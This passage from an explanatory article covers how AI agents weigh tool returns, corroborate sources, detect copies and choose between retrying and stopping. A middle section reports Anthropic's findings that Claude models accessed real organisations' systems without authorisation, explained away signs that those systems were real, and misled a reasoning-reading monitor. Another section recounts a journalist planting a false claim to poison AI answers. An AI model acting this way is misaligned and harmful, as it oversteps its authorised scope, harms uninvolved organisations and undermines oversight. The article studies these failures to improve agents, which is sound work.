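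Seventeen of the 19 models ignored a result in only 0.67% to 5.48% of the tasks that needed a tool. Skipped calls were much more common, at 11.80% to 28.53% across all 19 models. The best model, Grok-4.3, handled 86.33% of these tasks correctly, and most of its failures were skipped calls.

The table compares two model sizes from each of two families. The middle column counts only tasks on which the model called the tool, because otherwise there was no result to ignore.

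| Model | Ignored results, all tool tasks | Ignored results, after a call | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.43% | 38% | 98.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.17% | 15% | 77.73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.11% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.02% | 2% | 0% |

In both families, the larger model ignored fewer results, but the small Qwen model ignored fewer than the large Llama model, so size isn't the only factor. A model can also call tools often and still ignore what they return. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool for nearly every control question but ignored more than a third of the results it received when it needed them.

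These rates partly measure how well models follow instructions, because under the finance prompt the model must treat the tool return as "ground truth" and must not substitute a remembered value. Without that instruction, models might ignore more results. The Result-Ignore label also covers empty and vague answers, so not every case involves a model disbelieving the result.

Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. These figures come from the rule-based program alone, which counts some faithful paraphrases as failures. Soni suggests that remembered prices and ratios may compete with the return.

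### Passing both kinds of test

ToolFailBench rewards an agent for reporting a surprising value, while Yang and colleagues' planted-error tests penalise it for doing so. An agent that always believed its tools would accept every falsehood in the second test, and one that always preferred its memory would ignore correct values in the first. In both tests, a return can be well-formed and on topic yet contradict what the model remembers, so the agent can't tell from the return alone whether to believe it.

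To do well on both, an agent needs to estimate how likely its own value is to be correct now. A stock price changes daily, so a remembered $180 is almost certainly out of date, and even a mediocre tool is a better source. But the first animal to orbit the Earth can't change. Suppose a model gives Laika a probability of 0.999 and Albert II 0.001. If a search result naming Albert II is 90 times as likely when that answer is true as when it is false, the probability of Albert II rises only to 0.08, so the model should keep its answer.

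The agent also needs to know how often the tool makes this kind of error, and whether the agent can work out the answer itself. For instance, it can work out a sum but not a share price.

Even a well-informed agent would probably lose some points on ToolFailBench. The benchmark includes questions about statutes and drugs, where the facts often change slowly and a model's memory can be good evidence. An agent could then reasonably doubt an invented return, but it can't make another call to check it. It can report the tool's value and add that it looks wrong, which the finance prompt allows. Yang and colleagues count an answer that uses a false value as adoption even if it includes a warning, so the same honest answer could pass ToolFailBench and fail their tests.

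### Real systems that models took for a simulation

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required finding a hidden piece of information. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

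Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, explained away evidence that the systems they reached were real. Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise.

Several observations conflicted with the instructions. The models reached sites at real-world addresses, found security certificates that matched genuine ones, and encountered a sign-up page with bot protection. Outside organisations' security scanners also reacted to what Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 reasoned that the working sites were part of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" and that the scanners were scripted actors. If a model treats every realistic detail as a sign of a better simulation, no observation can count as evidence that the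 environment is real.

Some doubt was reasonable, since the instructions were evidence for it and the exercises did begin on simulated systems. The internal model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, and some replies seemed to arrive too fast for a real connection. To separate bias from honest doubt, Anthropic used methods that don't rely on the model's explanation.

One method was to show each tool return to a separate instance of the same model, without the rest of the run. These instances judged that 79% of the returns Mythos 5 had received were evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 itself had clearly read a return that way for only 1% of its actions. For the internal model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was testing the internet. The gaps probably overstate the bias, because the separate instances hadn't read the instructions, which gave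 the original models some reason to expect a simulation.

Another method was to edit the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan and rerun the model from that point. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system or a simulated one. Honest doubt about whether the target was real can't explain this, because the model's behaviour stayed the same when its stated belief changed.

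When told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped following its original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the conversation, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum contributed to its biased reading of new evidence.

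### How Anthropic judged the behaviour

Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It initially treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their written reasoning alone.

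Anthropic's revised assessment concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It considered the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. It called the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, and found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

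Anthropic found no single cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain.

Written reasoning can also mislead someone checking a log. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. When it read the reasoning, the monitor also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It is therefore safer to read the tool returns and actions before the model's explanation of them.

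When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which this time was true.

The same question arose after a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

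### When a 5% chance is enough to stop

An agent should stop and ask even when it thinks the chance that a system is real is well below 50%. Pausing loses only a little time if the system is simulated, but continuing could harm people who have nothing to do with the task if it is real.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is real, the agent's next action would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is, and pausing to ask would cause a loss of 10. Going ahead has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, which is five times the loss from pausing. Pausing is better whenever the chance that the system is real is above 1%, which is the loss from pausing divided by the loss from the action (10/1,000). The same rule applies to rereading a value that may be stale.

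Weak evidence can be enough to raise the chance that a system is real to 1%. If its instructions lead the agent to put that chance at only 0.1%, an observation about 10 times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one is enough. Making it more likely than not that the system is real would take an observation about 1,000 times as likely on a real system.

The calculation assumes that pausing always prevents the loss. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2%. The agent also shouldn't have to pause at every step, because one clear answer from the operator can settle the question for the rest of the run.

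Developers can make it easier for an agent to stop. When Anthropic reran the internal model with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down.

Anthropic's questioning of Mythos 5 included a case much like the worked example. The model gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, without new evidence. With the losses in the worked example, even a 2% chance gives an expected loss of 20, twice the loss from pausing.

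## Checking a return against other sources

An agent can compare a return with another source even when the return looks normal. A second source corroborates a claim if it supports the claim and its errors don't depend on the first source's. Two sources that copied the same mistake from the same place will also agree, so an agent needs to know where its sources got their information before it counts them separately.

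### How much a second source adds

Suppose a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source that supports the claim raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, and a second, independent source raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

Now suppose that half the time the second source copies the first, and otherwise it gets its answer independently. If the first source is right, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If the first source is wrong, the second repeats the mistake with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first source is right by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, raising them from 4 to 1 (0.80) to 6 to 1 (0.86). If the second source always copies, it agrees whether the first is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

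The table extends this to more sources, each of which decides separately whether to copy the first.

| Sources that agree | All independent | Later ones copy half the time | Later ones always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Five sources that copy half the time provide only slightly more evidence than two independent ones. Copying doesn't weaken the evidence from disagreement, though, because a source that contradicts the first can't have copied it on that point. The odds therefore return to even as long as the rate of copying is below 100%.

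Sources can also share errors without copying each other. Two weather apps may use the same forecast, and two search tools may use the same index.

### An invented hot dog champion

A false claim from a single source can spread quickly. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article from February 2026, the journalist Thomas Germain described planting one on his personal website. He ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

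More pages soon mentioned the claim, including a couple of blog posts and Germain's own BBC article explaining that it was false. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival claim about a later contest in Paris, the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because more pages now mentioned his version. If so, the article that exposed the false claim also helped keep it in the tool's answers. An agent should therefore check whether a page supports a claim or only mentions it.

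Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, a change the company calls a clarification of existing rules, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

Copying is also common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the articles examined were only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated material. False matches accounted for 27 pairs, mostly pages with the same standard text.

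### How models weigh copies and source names

Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies as confirmations. They wrote false claims about invented people, so the models could judge them only by the reports in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three outlets, with a note that all are reprints |
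|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

Copies from different outlets persuaded the two small models, even when they had the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually believed a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to judge every claim when it had the note, and its rise from 64% to 76% without the note could be due to chance. All four models are now old, and the test did not cover claims that a model could check against its own knowledge.

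Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted repeated claims more often when the wording differed. When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. But different wording is weak evidence that reports are independent, since a language model can reword a story in seconds.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or thing, each table attributed to a made-up source. The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Showing a social media user's table twice reversed the preference for the government in every model, although the second copy came from the same user. Naming two users above a single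 copy of the table had much less effect.

The two studies seem to disagree about repetition from one source, which had no effect on Llama 3.2 3B in the first study but swayed it in the second. This may be because the model could reject a claim in the first study but had to choose between two versions in the second.

Preferences among real websites can also distort an agent's choices. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Ten preferred hotels from Booking.com over hotels from other sites that met the same requirements, and half avoided those from Expedia. The researchers also looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. When the worse item came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the agent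 chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2%.

Agents chose the same item more often when it was relabelled as coming from a preferred site, so differences between items don't fully explain the preference. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a site's name can suggest details that a short search result leaves out, and supplying those details reduced the preference. But an agent that prefers certain sites may pick its second source from among them even if that source isn't independent of the first.

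### A checking procedure

Suppose an agent is writing about a town's new swimming pool, and five news pages put the cost at £12 million. It can check the figure as follows:

1. Trace the claim to its origin by following links, agency credits and phrases such as "according to the council". Four pages carry the same agency story, and both that story and the fifth page rely on a council press release.
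2. Merge the copies, keeping any detail that appears in only one of them. The agent now has one source for the cost, the press release.
3. Choose a second source that would fail differently. A sixth news page probably relies on the same press release. The council's payments database is a better choice, because the agent can add up the payments to the builder and compare a calculation with a document.
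4. Decide beforehand what result would change the answer. The agent might keep the £12 million figure if the payments total between £11 million and £13 million, and otherwise report both figures. This makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.
5. Stop when another check would cost more than it could save.

Merging copies in software before the model reads them is safer than relying on the model to discount them, but matching text can miss reworded copies. Metales and colleagues' first detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions reworded by three language models. A second detector looked for new names of people, places and organisations in the later report. They tested both detectors together on real articles with planted claims, showing the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for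 plain copies and 14% for rewrites, but was 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The two models tested also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

Merging independent reports discards evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed how they divided evidence into records without changing its wording. Splitting one source's text into four records raised its influence on four small models by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. They also prove that text alone can't always reveal the right grouping, because two reports can read the same whether one copied the other or each drew on separate evidence. The agent then needs other information, such as an agency credit or a publication history.

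An agent that decides beforehand how it would act on each result may find that a planned check is pointless. If one source has brought the odds to 4 to 1, disagreement from a second source that is also right 80% of the time only brings them back to even. The check is useful only if the agent would act differently at even odds, such as by leaving the figure out. An independent source that is right 95% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19. If it agrees, the odds rise to 76 to 1, and if it disagrees, they become almost 5 to 1 against the first answer.

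The rule for stopping is the same as for rereading a stale value. If the odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is right, it has a 20% chance of being wrong, so when a wrong answer means a loss of 100, even a perfect check is worth at most 20. At 76 to 1, a perfect check is worth at most 1.3, so the agent should stop if the next check costs 2.

Tracing also needs a limit on the number of steps. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five agents more than 11,000 times in environments with poisoned search results, fabricated networks of references and traps that led agents into endless loops. Agents that were better at resisting false content were often worse at escaping the traps.

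### Checks that return the same error

Checking a tool's return again helps only if the check produces better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026) tested this in *When Tools Silently Lie* with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks on small tables, such as finding the store with the highest revenue. The tool runs correctly, but software then alters its return, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store. The table never changes, so the agent can find the right answer if it gets an unaltered view of the rows.

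Three agent programs running a GPT model completed between 92% and 99% of 118 tasks when returns were correct. They completed 59% to 67% when returns were altered, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points.

The researchers then compared ways of using a second attempt, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. The software altered only the first suitable return in each run. The table gives the success rates and average times for runs with an altered return.

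| Method | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Start again without seeing the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Check the first answer against the data | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same check, with a list of common errors for both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

Starting again worked well because the fault had usually passed by then. Telling the agent to check its first answer had no clear advantage, though its 90% score may be too low. On a subset of 20 tasks, the automatic scorer gave this method 80%, while people judged that it had succeeded every time.

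A smaller test on public data confirmed that the evidence agents received mattered more than whether they started over or reviewed their earlier work. With correct evidence on the second attempt, agents succeeded in 48 of 48 runs when they started over and in 47 of 48 when they reviewed their work. When they received false evidence again on the second attempt, they failed all 48 runs with either method.

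Recurring faults are therefore much harder to correct. The researchers ran 1,572 two-attempt trials in which the software altered each suitable return with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 trials, the agent saw a false answer, made a relevant check, and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned altered evidence. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but the scorer could match the unaltered evidence to the correct answer in only one trial. In most of these trials, the agent probably had not ignored a clear correction.

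An agent that has read a table through a faulty connection may corroborate it by opening the original file by another route, whereas rereading it through the same connection is only a retry.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

The arithmetic so far assumes that the agent knows how reliable each source is. Truth discovery estimates reliability from the answers that several sources give to many questions. This is difficult because it requires the right answers, which can't be identified without knowing which sources are reliable.

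The Dawid-Skene model, a standard method for combining answers from people or programs, deals with this by estimating each in turn. The full model estimates how often each source gives each wrong answer, such as 1888 for 1883 on the bridge plaque. A simpler version gives each source a single reliability and works as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting reliability.
2. Calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question, giving more weight to more reliable sources.
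3. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose sources A, B and C answer ten yes-or-no questions. They all agree on six, and C disagrees with A and B on the other four. If each source starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.7, the answer that A and B share on a disputed question has odds of (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) of being correct, or a probability of 0.7. C's answer then has a probability of 0.3. The six answers that all three share each have a probability of 0.93. Averaging each source's probabilities over the ten questions raises the estimated accuracy of A and B to 0.84 and lowers C's to 0.68.

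In the next round, A and B have more weight, so the scores of their disputed answers rise to 0.93. Their reliability rises to 0.96, and C's falls to 0.62. Over further rounds, reliability approaches 1 for A and B and 0.6 for C.

That conclusion is sensible if the sources are independent. But if B copied A and A was wrong about the four disputed questions, the method ranks C last even though C is the only source that got everything right.

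### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), proposed a way to detect copying between sources from their answers alone. Two good sources will often give the same true answer, but independent sources seldom give the same wrong answer when many wrong answers are possible, so shared errors suggest copying.

In one example, five websites, S1 to S5, list the employers of five researchers. S1 has every employer right, S2 has three right, and S3 has two. S4 copies S3 exactly, and S5 copies it with one change. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers because each of S3's mistakes gets three votes.

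To see how the method works, suppose a source that doesn't copy is wrong 20% of the time, each question has five possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. For each question, the odds that two sources are linked by copying then change as follows:

- **Same true answer:** multiply the odds by 1.2.
- **Same false answer:** multiply the odds by about 20.
- **Different answers:** multiply the odds by 0.2.

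S1 and S2 share three true answers and differ on two. If the odds of copying start out even, this evidence lowers them to about 0.07 to 1, so copying is unlikely. S3 and S4 share two true answers and three false ones, which raises their odds of copying to about 12,000 to 1.

The method then discounts copied votes. A copier counts as 0.2 of a vote, the chance that it got the answer independently, and a source linked to two others counts as 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. An answer shared by the three linked sites therefore gets 1.24 votes, fewer than the two from S1 and S2 when they agree. This corrects two of the three mistakes. The last researcher's employer remains wrong because S1 and S2 disagree on it. Giving more weight to more accurate sources corrects it, because S1 is the most accurate.

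In *Data Fusion* (2015), a later account of the method, the same researchers also use accuracy to work out which of two sources copied the other. A source is more likely to be the copier if its overall accuracy differs greatly from the accuracy of the answers the two sources share.

The method relies on mistakes, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that it becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source. The method also depends on identifying which answers are false, and a large group of copiers can distort that step. If it starts from the simple vote in the example, all five of S3's answers look true, and the odds that S3 and S4 are linked are only 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 to 1, instead of 12,000 to 1.

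### Agents built on the same model

Language-model agents can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because many of them run on the same underlying model. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, November 2026) presents a method for this called BP-TD. It adds a discount to the simpler Dawid-Skene model so that a group of related agents counts as about one vote. One version groups agents by their underlying model, and another groups agents that often give the same answers. Neither version requires knowing which answers are right.

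The main test used 13 agents built on five small models. Six ran on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen2.5 and one on each of the other three models. Suppose the Llama agents all answer B, the Qwen agents and one other answer C, and the last two answer A and D. B wins a simple vote by 6 to 5 over C. If each underlying model has one vote, C wins with two votes, and A, B and D get one each.

This pool suits the method because the Llama group was the largest but also the weakest. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the Llama agents were right 43% to 49% of the time and the Qwen agents 76% to 83%. A majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 71.6% for BP-TD with agents grouped by model. On 10,000 MMLU questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

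Dawid-Skene was right only 50.0% of the time on the smaller set. It rated the Llama agents as the most reliable because they agreed with each other, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions. With simulated independent agents, it did slightly better than a majority vote, so the agents' shared errors caused the failure.

The discount lowers accuracy when the largest group is right. Berti-Equille tested hundreds of smaller pools drawn from the same agents. On MMLU, grouping by model beat a majority vote in 98% of random pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, but did worse in 84% of those whose largest group was. Neither of two statistics that can be computed without known answers could reliably distinguish these cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, grouping by model scored 58.6% and a majority vote scored 65.0%, though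 the difference could be due to chance.

Another test added simulated agents, all giving the same wrong answer, until they formed the majority. Grouping by model kept accuracy at about 86%, and grouping by agreement kept it at about 72% when the new agents appeared to run on different models. A version that looked for shared mistakes, like the method of Dong and colleagues, scored about 46%, because the majority's wrong answers looked correct, which hid the mistakes its members shared.

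If all the sources share an error, none of these methods can detect it, because the sources don't disagree. Questions with known answers can expose the error, as they can for a single tool that is consistently wrong, and even a few are valuable. Berti-Equille used 20 such questions to select the best single agent and reached 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD, which used none.

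## Choosing between retrying, checking, falling back and stopping

An agent that suspects a fault can retry the call, repair it, check the value elsewhere, answer without the tool, or stop and ask. The best choice depends on the fault, and agents often fail tasks they could have completed because they choose a response that suits a different fault.

### Matching the response to the fault

| Fault | Suitable response | Result of a poor match |
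|---|---|---|
| Temporary outage | Wait, then retry | An agent that stops at once abandons a task it could have finished |
| Permanent outage or missing tool | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | Retries use up the agent's steps |
| Malformed call | Correct the arguments and call again | The same call produces the same error |
| Truncated return | Request the missing part | The agent reports a partial total as complete |
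| Suspicious value | Check it with an independent source | A retry may return the same false value, which looks like confirmation |
| Timeout on a payment or other change | Find out whether the change took effect | A retry may charge the customer twice |
| No usable evidence | Answer from training if that is reliable enough, otherwise stop or ask | The agent guesses, or withholds something it knows |

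In Kraishan's experiments with single faults, agents had much more trouble when they lost a tool than when a tool timed out. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a false value matched a fault-free run almost as often, between 59.2% and 60.4% of the time. When a tool became unavailable, the figure fell to 39.9%, since retrying could not restore the tool and the agent needed a new plan. This measure covers only what the agent changed in its environment, so it misses false values that the agent only passed on to the user.

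### When to stop retrying

Suppose 80% of a tool's failures are temporary and the rest are permanent. A retry clears a temporary failure 90% of the time and never clears a permanent one. If one retry fails, the probability that the failure is temporary is:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29

A second failed retry lowers it to 0.008/0.208, or about 0.04.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the failure is temporary | Chance that the next retry works |
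|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 72% |
| 1 | 29% | 26% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |

If a result is worth 100 and each retry subtracts 5, the agent should retry twice and then change method, because a third retry would gain only about 3 on average. It should change sooner if it has a good alternative. For example, if a backup tool works 60% of the time and using it subtracts the same amount, the agent should retry once and then use the backup, since a second retry has only a 26% chance of working.

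The 80% figure should depend on the error message. "Too many requests" usually indicates a temporary problem, while "page not found" usually indicates a permanent one. The calculation assumes that retries succeed or fail independently, but retries in quick succession may all fall in the same outage. The agent should wait longer between attempts, or for as long as the error message specifies.

Agents rarely repeat an identical call many times. In Kraishan's runs with a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of cases, depending on the fault, but did so with identical arguments in under 2%. Changing the arguments helps after a malformed call but not when the tool is down.

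### Retrying an action that may have worked

Retrying is safe for actions that only read information, but it can charge a customer twice when a payment request times out. The payment may never have started, may have gone through without a confirmation, or may still be in progress, and a retry is right only in the first case.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When told to perform each action exactly once, the strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions that had succeeded without a confirmation. They checked whether the action had happened before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and the models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

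Better judgement by the model can't fully solve this. Li proves that if there is no known limit on how long a request can stay in progress, an agent that relies on lookups alone must sometimes either duplicate the action or leave it undone. The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request and reuses when it retries, so that the service carries out the request only once. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

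A key's label can also lead an agent to choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

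### Why hints help more than extra attempts

ToolBench-X, which Tian and colleagues released in June 2026, tests whether agents can find the right response to a fault. It has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five hazards. For each hazard, the table gives an example, the recovery needed and the average accuracy of 12 models.

| Hazard | Example | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | A number arrives with an added unit | Extract the value and restore the expected format | 58% |
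| Specification drift | A field has a new name that the documentation lacks | Match the new name to the old one | 42% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out | Retry a few times, then use a fallback | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools return inconsistent evidence | Check that each is complete, then resolve the difference | 32% |
| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops an argument | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26% |

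The hazards affect different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these gaps. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%.

Every task has at least one route to the correct answer. The researchers ran a recovery route for each task automatically, and human reviewers checked it. An agent's failure therefore doesn't mean the task was impossible, although the agent may lack the skill to find the route.

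After the first failed call, models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs and gave up in fewer than 12%. A model's retry rate had little relation to its accuracy. Among failed runs, 48.6% involved many further calls that didn't solve the problem, and 26.7% ended early or with an invalid answer.

An experiment with 200 tasks and five models tested what the agents lacked. Hazards lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points compared with working tools. Giving an agent ten more rounds after it failed recovered only 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools recovered 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 52.0% with extra rounds and 84.0% with hints.

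This suggests that the agents could often recover once they knew what had gone wrong. But the hints came from researchers who had planted the fault, and agents received them only after the benchmark had marked their answer as wrong. A deployed agent has no one to tell it what the fault is or that its answer is wrong. The result supports improving error messages and diagnosis before allowing longer runs.

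### Finding another route

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested replanning more directly with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Some tasks have a single route to the goal, while others have substitute tools or whole alternative routes. The researchers ran each task without faults and with four kinds of fault, which could be temporary or permanent, with or without an error message. An agent counted as recovering if it retried a temporary fault successfully, found another route, or stopped when no route remained.

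The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models whose prompt warned that tools might fail and outlined what to do.

| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| False value without an error | 28% | 18% |

When agents saw an error message, they recovered from most faults that a retry could fix, but from fewer than two in five of those that required a different approach or a decision to stop. They often failed when there was no error message, even if a single retry would have returned the correct value, because they had no reason to retry.

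The warning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 considerably with temporary errors but less with permanent ones. When there were no faults, the model completed 77.0% of tasks. With temporary errors, it completed 49.0% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With permanent errors, it completed 27.0% without the warning and 39.5% with it.

Agents did best on tasks with a simple substitute tool, worse on tasks with no alternative, and worse still as the number of interacting routes grew. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a 17.9-point gain in completing fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery. Six models from several developers are a small basis for a trend, but the result is consistent with ToolBench-X, where large commercial models had no clear advantage.

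### Rejecting a return requires a sound fallback

An agent that rejects a tool output needs a substitute. Zhang and colleagues, whose earlier experiments compared misleading tools with no evidence, tried two simple repairs on HotpotQA. The first was a prompt warning that tool feedback might be unreliable. The second ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two results shared at least half of their combined vocabulary. Otherwise, the agent received a message that there were no results.

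The table shows the change in F1, the word-overlap score, when 30%, 50% or 70% of returns were corrupted.

| Repair and model | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Sceptical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Repeated search, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Repeated search, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The repeated search never let a corrupted return through to Qwen, but at 70% corruption it accepted only 106 of 1,279 returns, or 8%. If each search has an independent 30% chance of being sound, both are sound 9% of the time, so the check was probably also discarding most of the sound returns. It would also fail to catch a fault that returned the same false result twice.

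When the check rejects a tool's output, the agent must rely on what it already knows. Without evidence, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama 2.9, which may explain why the same check helped Qwen and harmed Llama. Zhang and colleagues divided the questions by whether Qwen could answer them without evidence. At 70% corruption, the check raised success by 50.0 points on the 60 questions Qwen could answer and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. The 50.0-point gain partly reflects how the questions were chosen, because rejecting the evidence returns the agent to the condition used to select them. When the researchers divided the questions using a separate memory test, the gain was 27.4 points and the loss was 1.3. Most of the losses on questions Qwen could not answer from memory were too small to distinguish from chance.

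Whether the fallback is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one costs 40, and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right from memory, answering is worth:

10p − 40(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. A model that can reliably name Laika as the first animal in orbit should answer even if its search tool fails. Qwen, which could answer only one in five HotpotQA questions without evidence, should usually stop. If a person can settle the matter, the agent should ask when the expected gain outweighs the interruption.

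### Acting when a decisive record is missing

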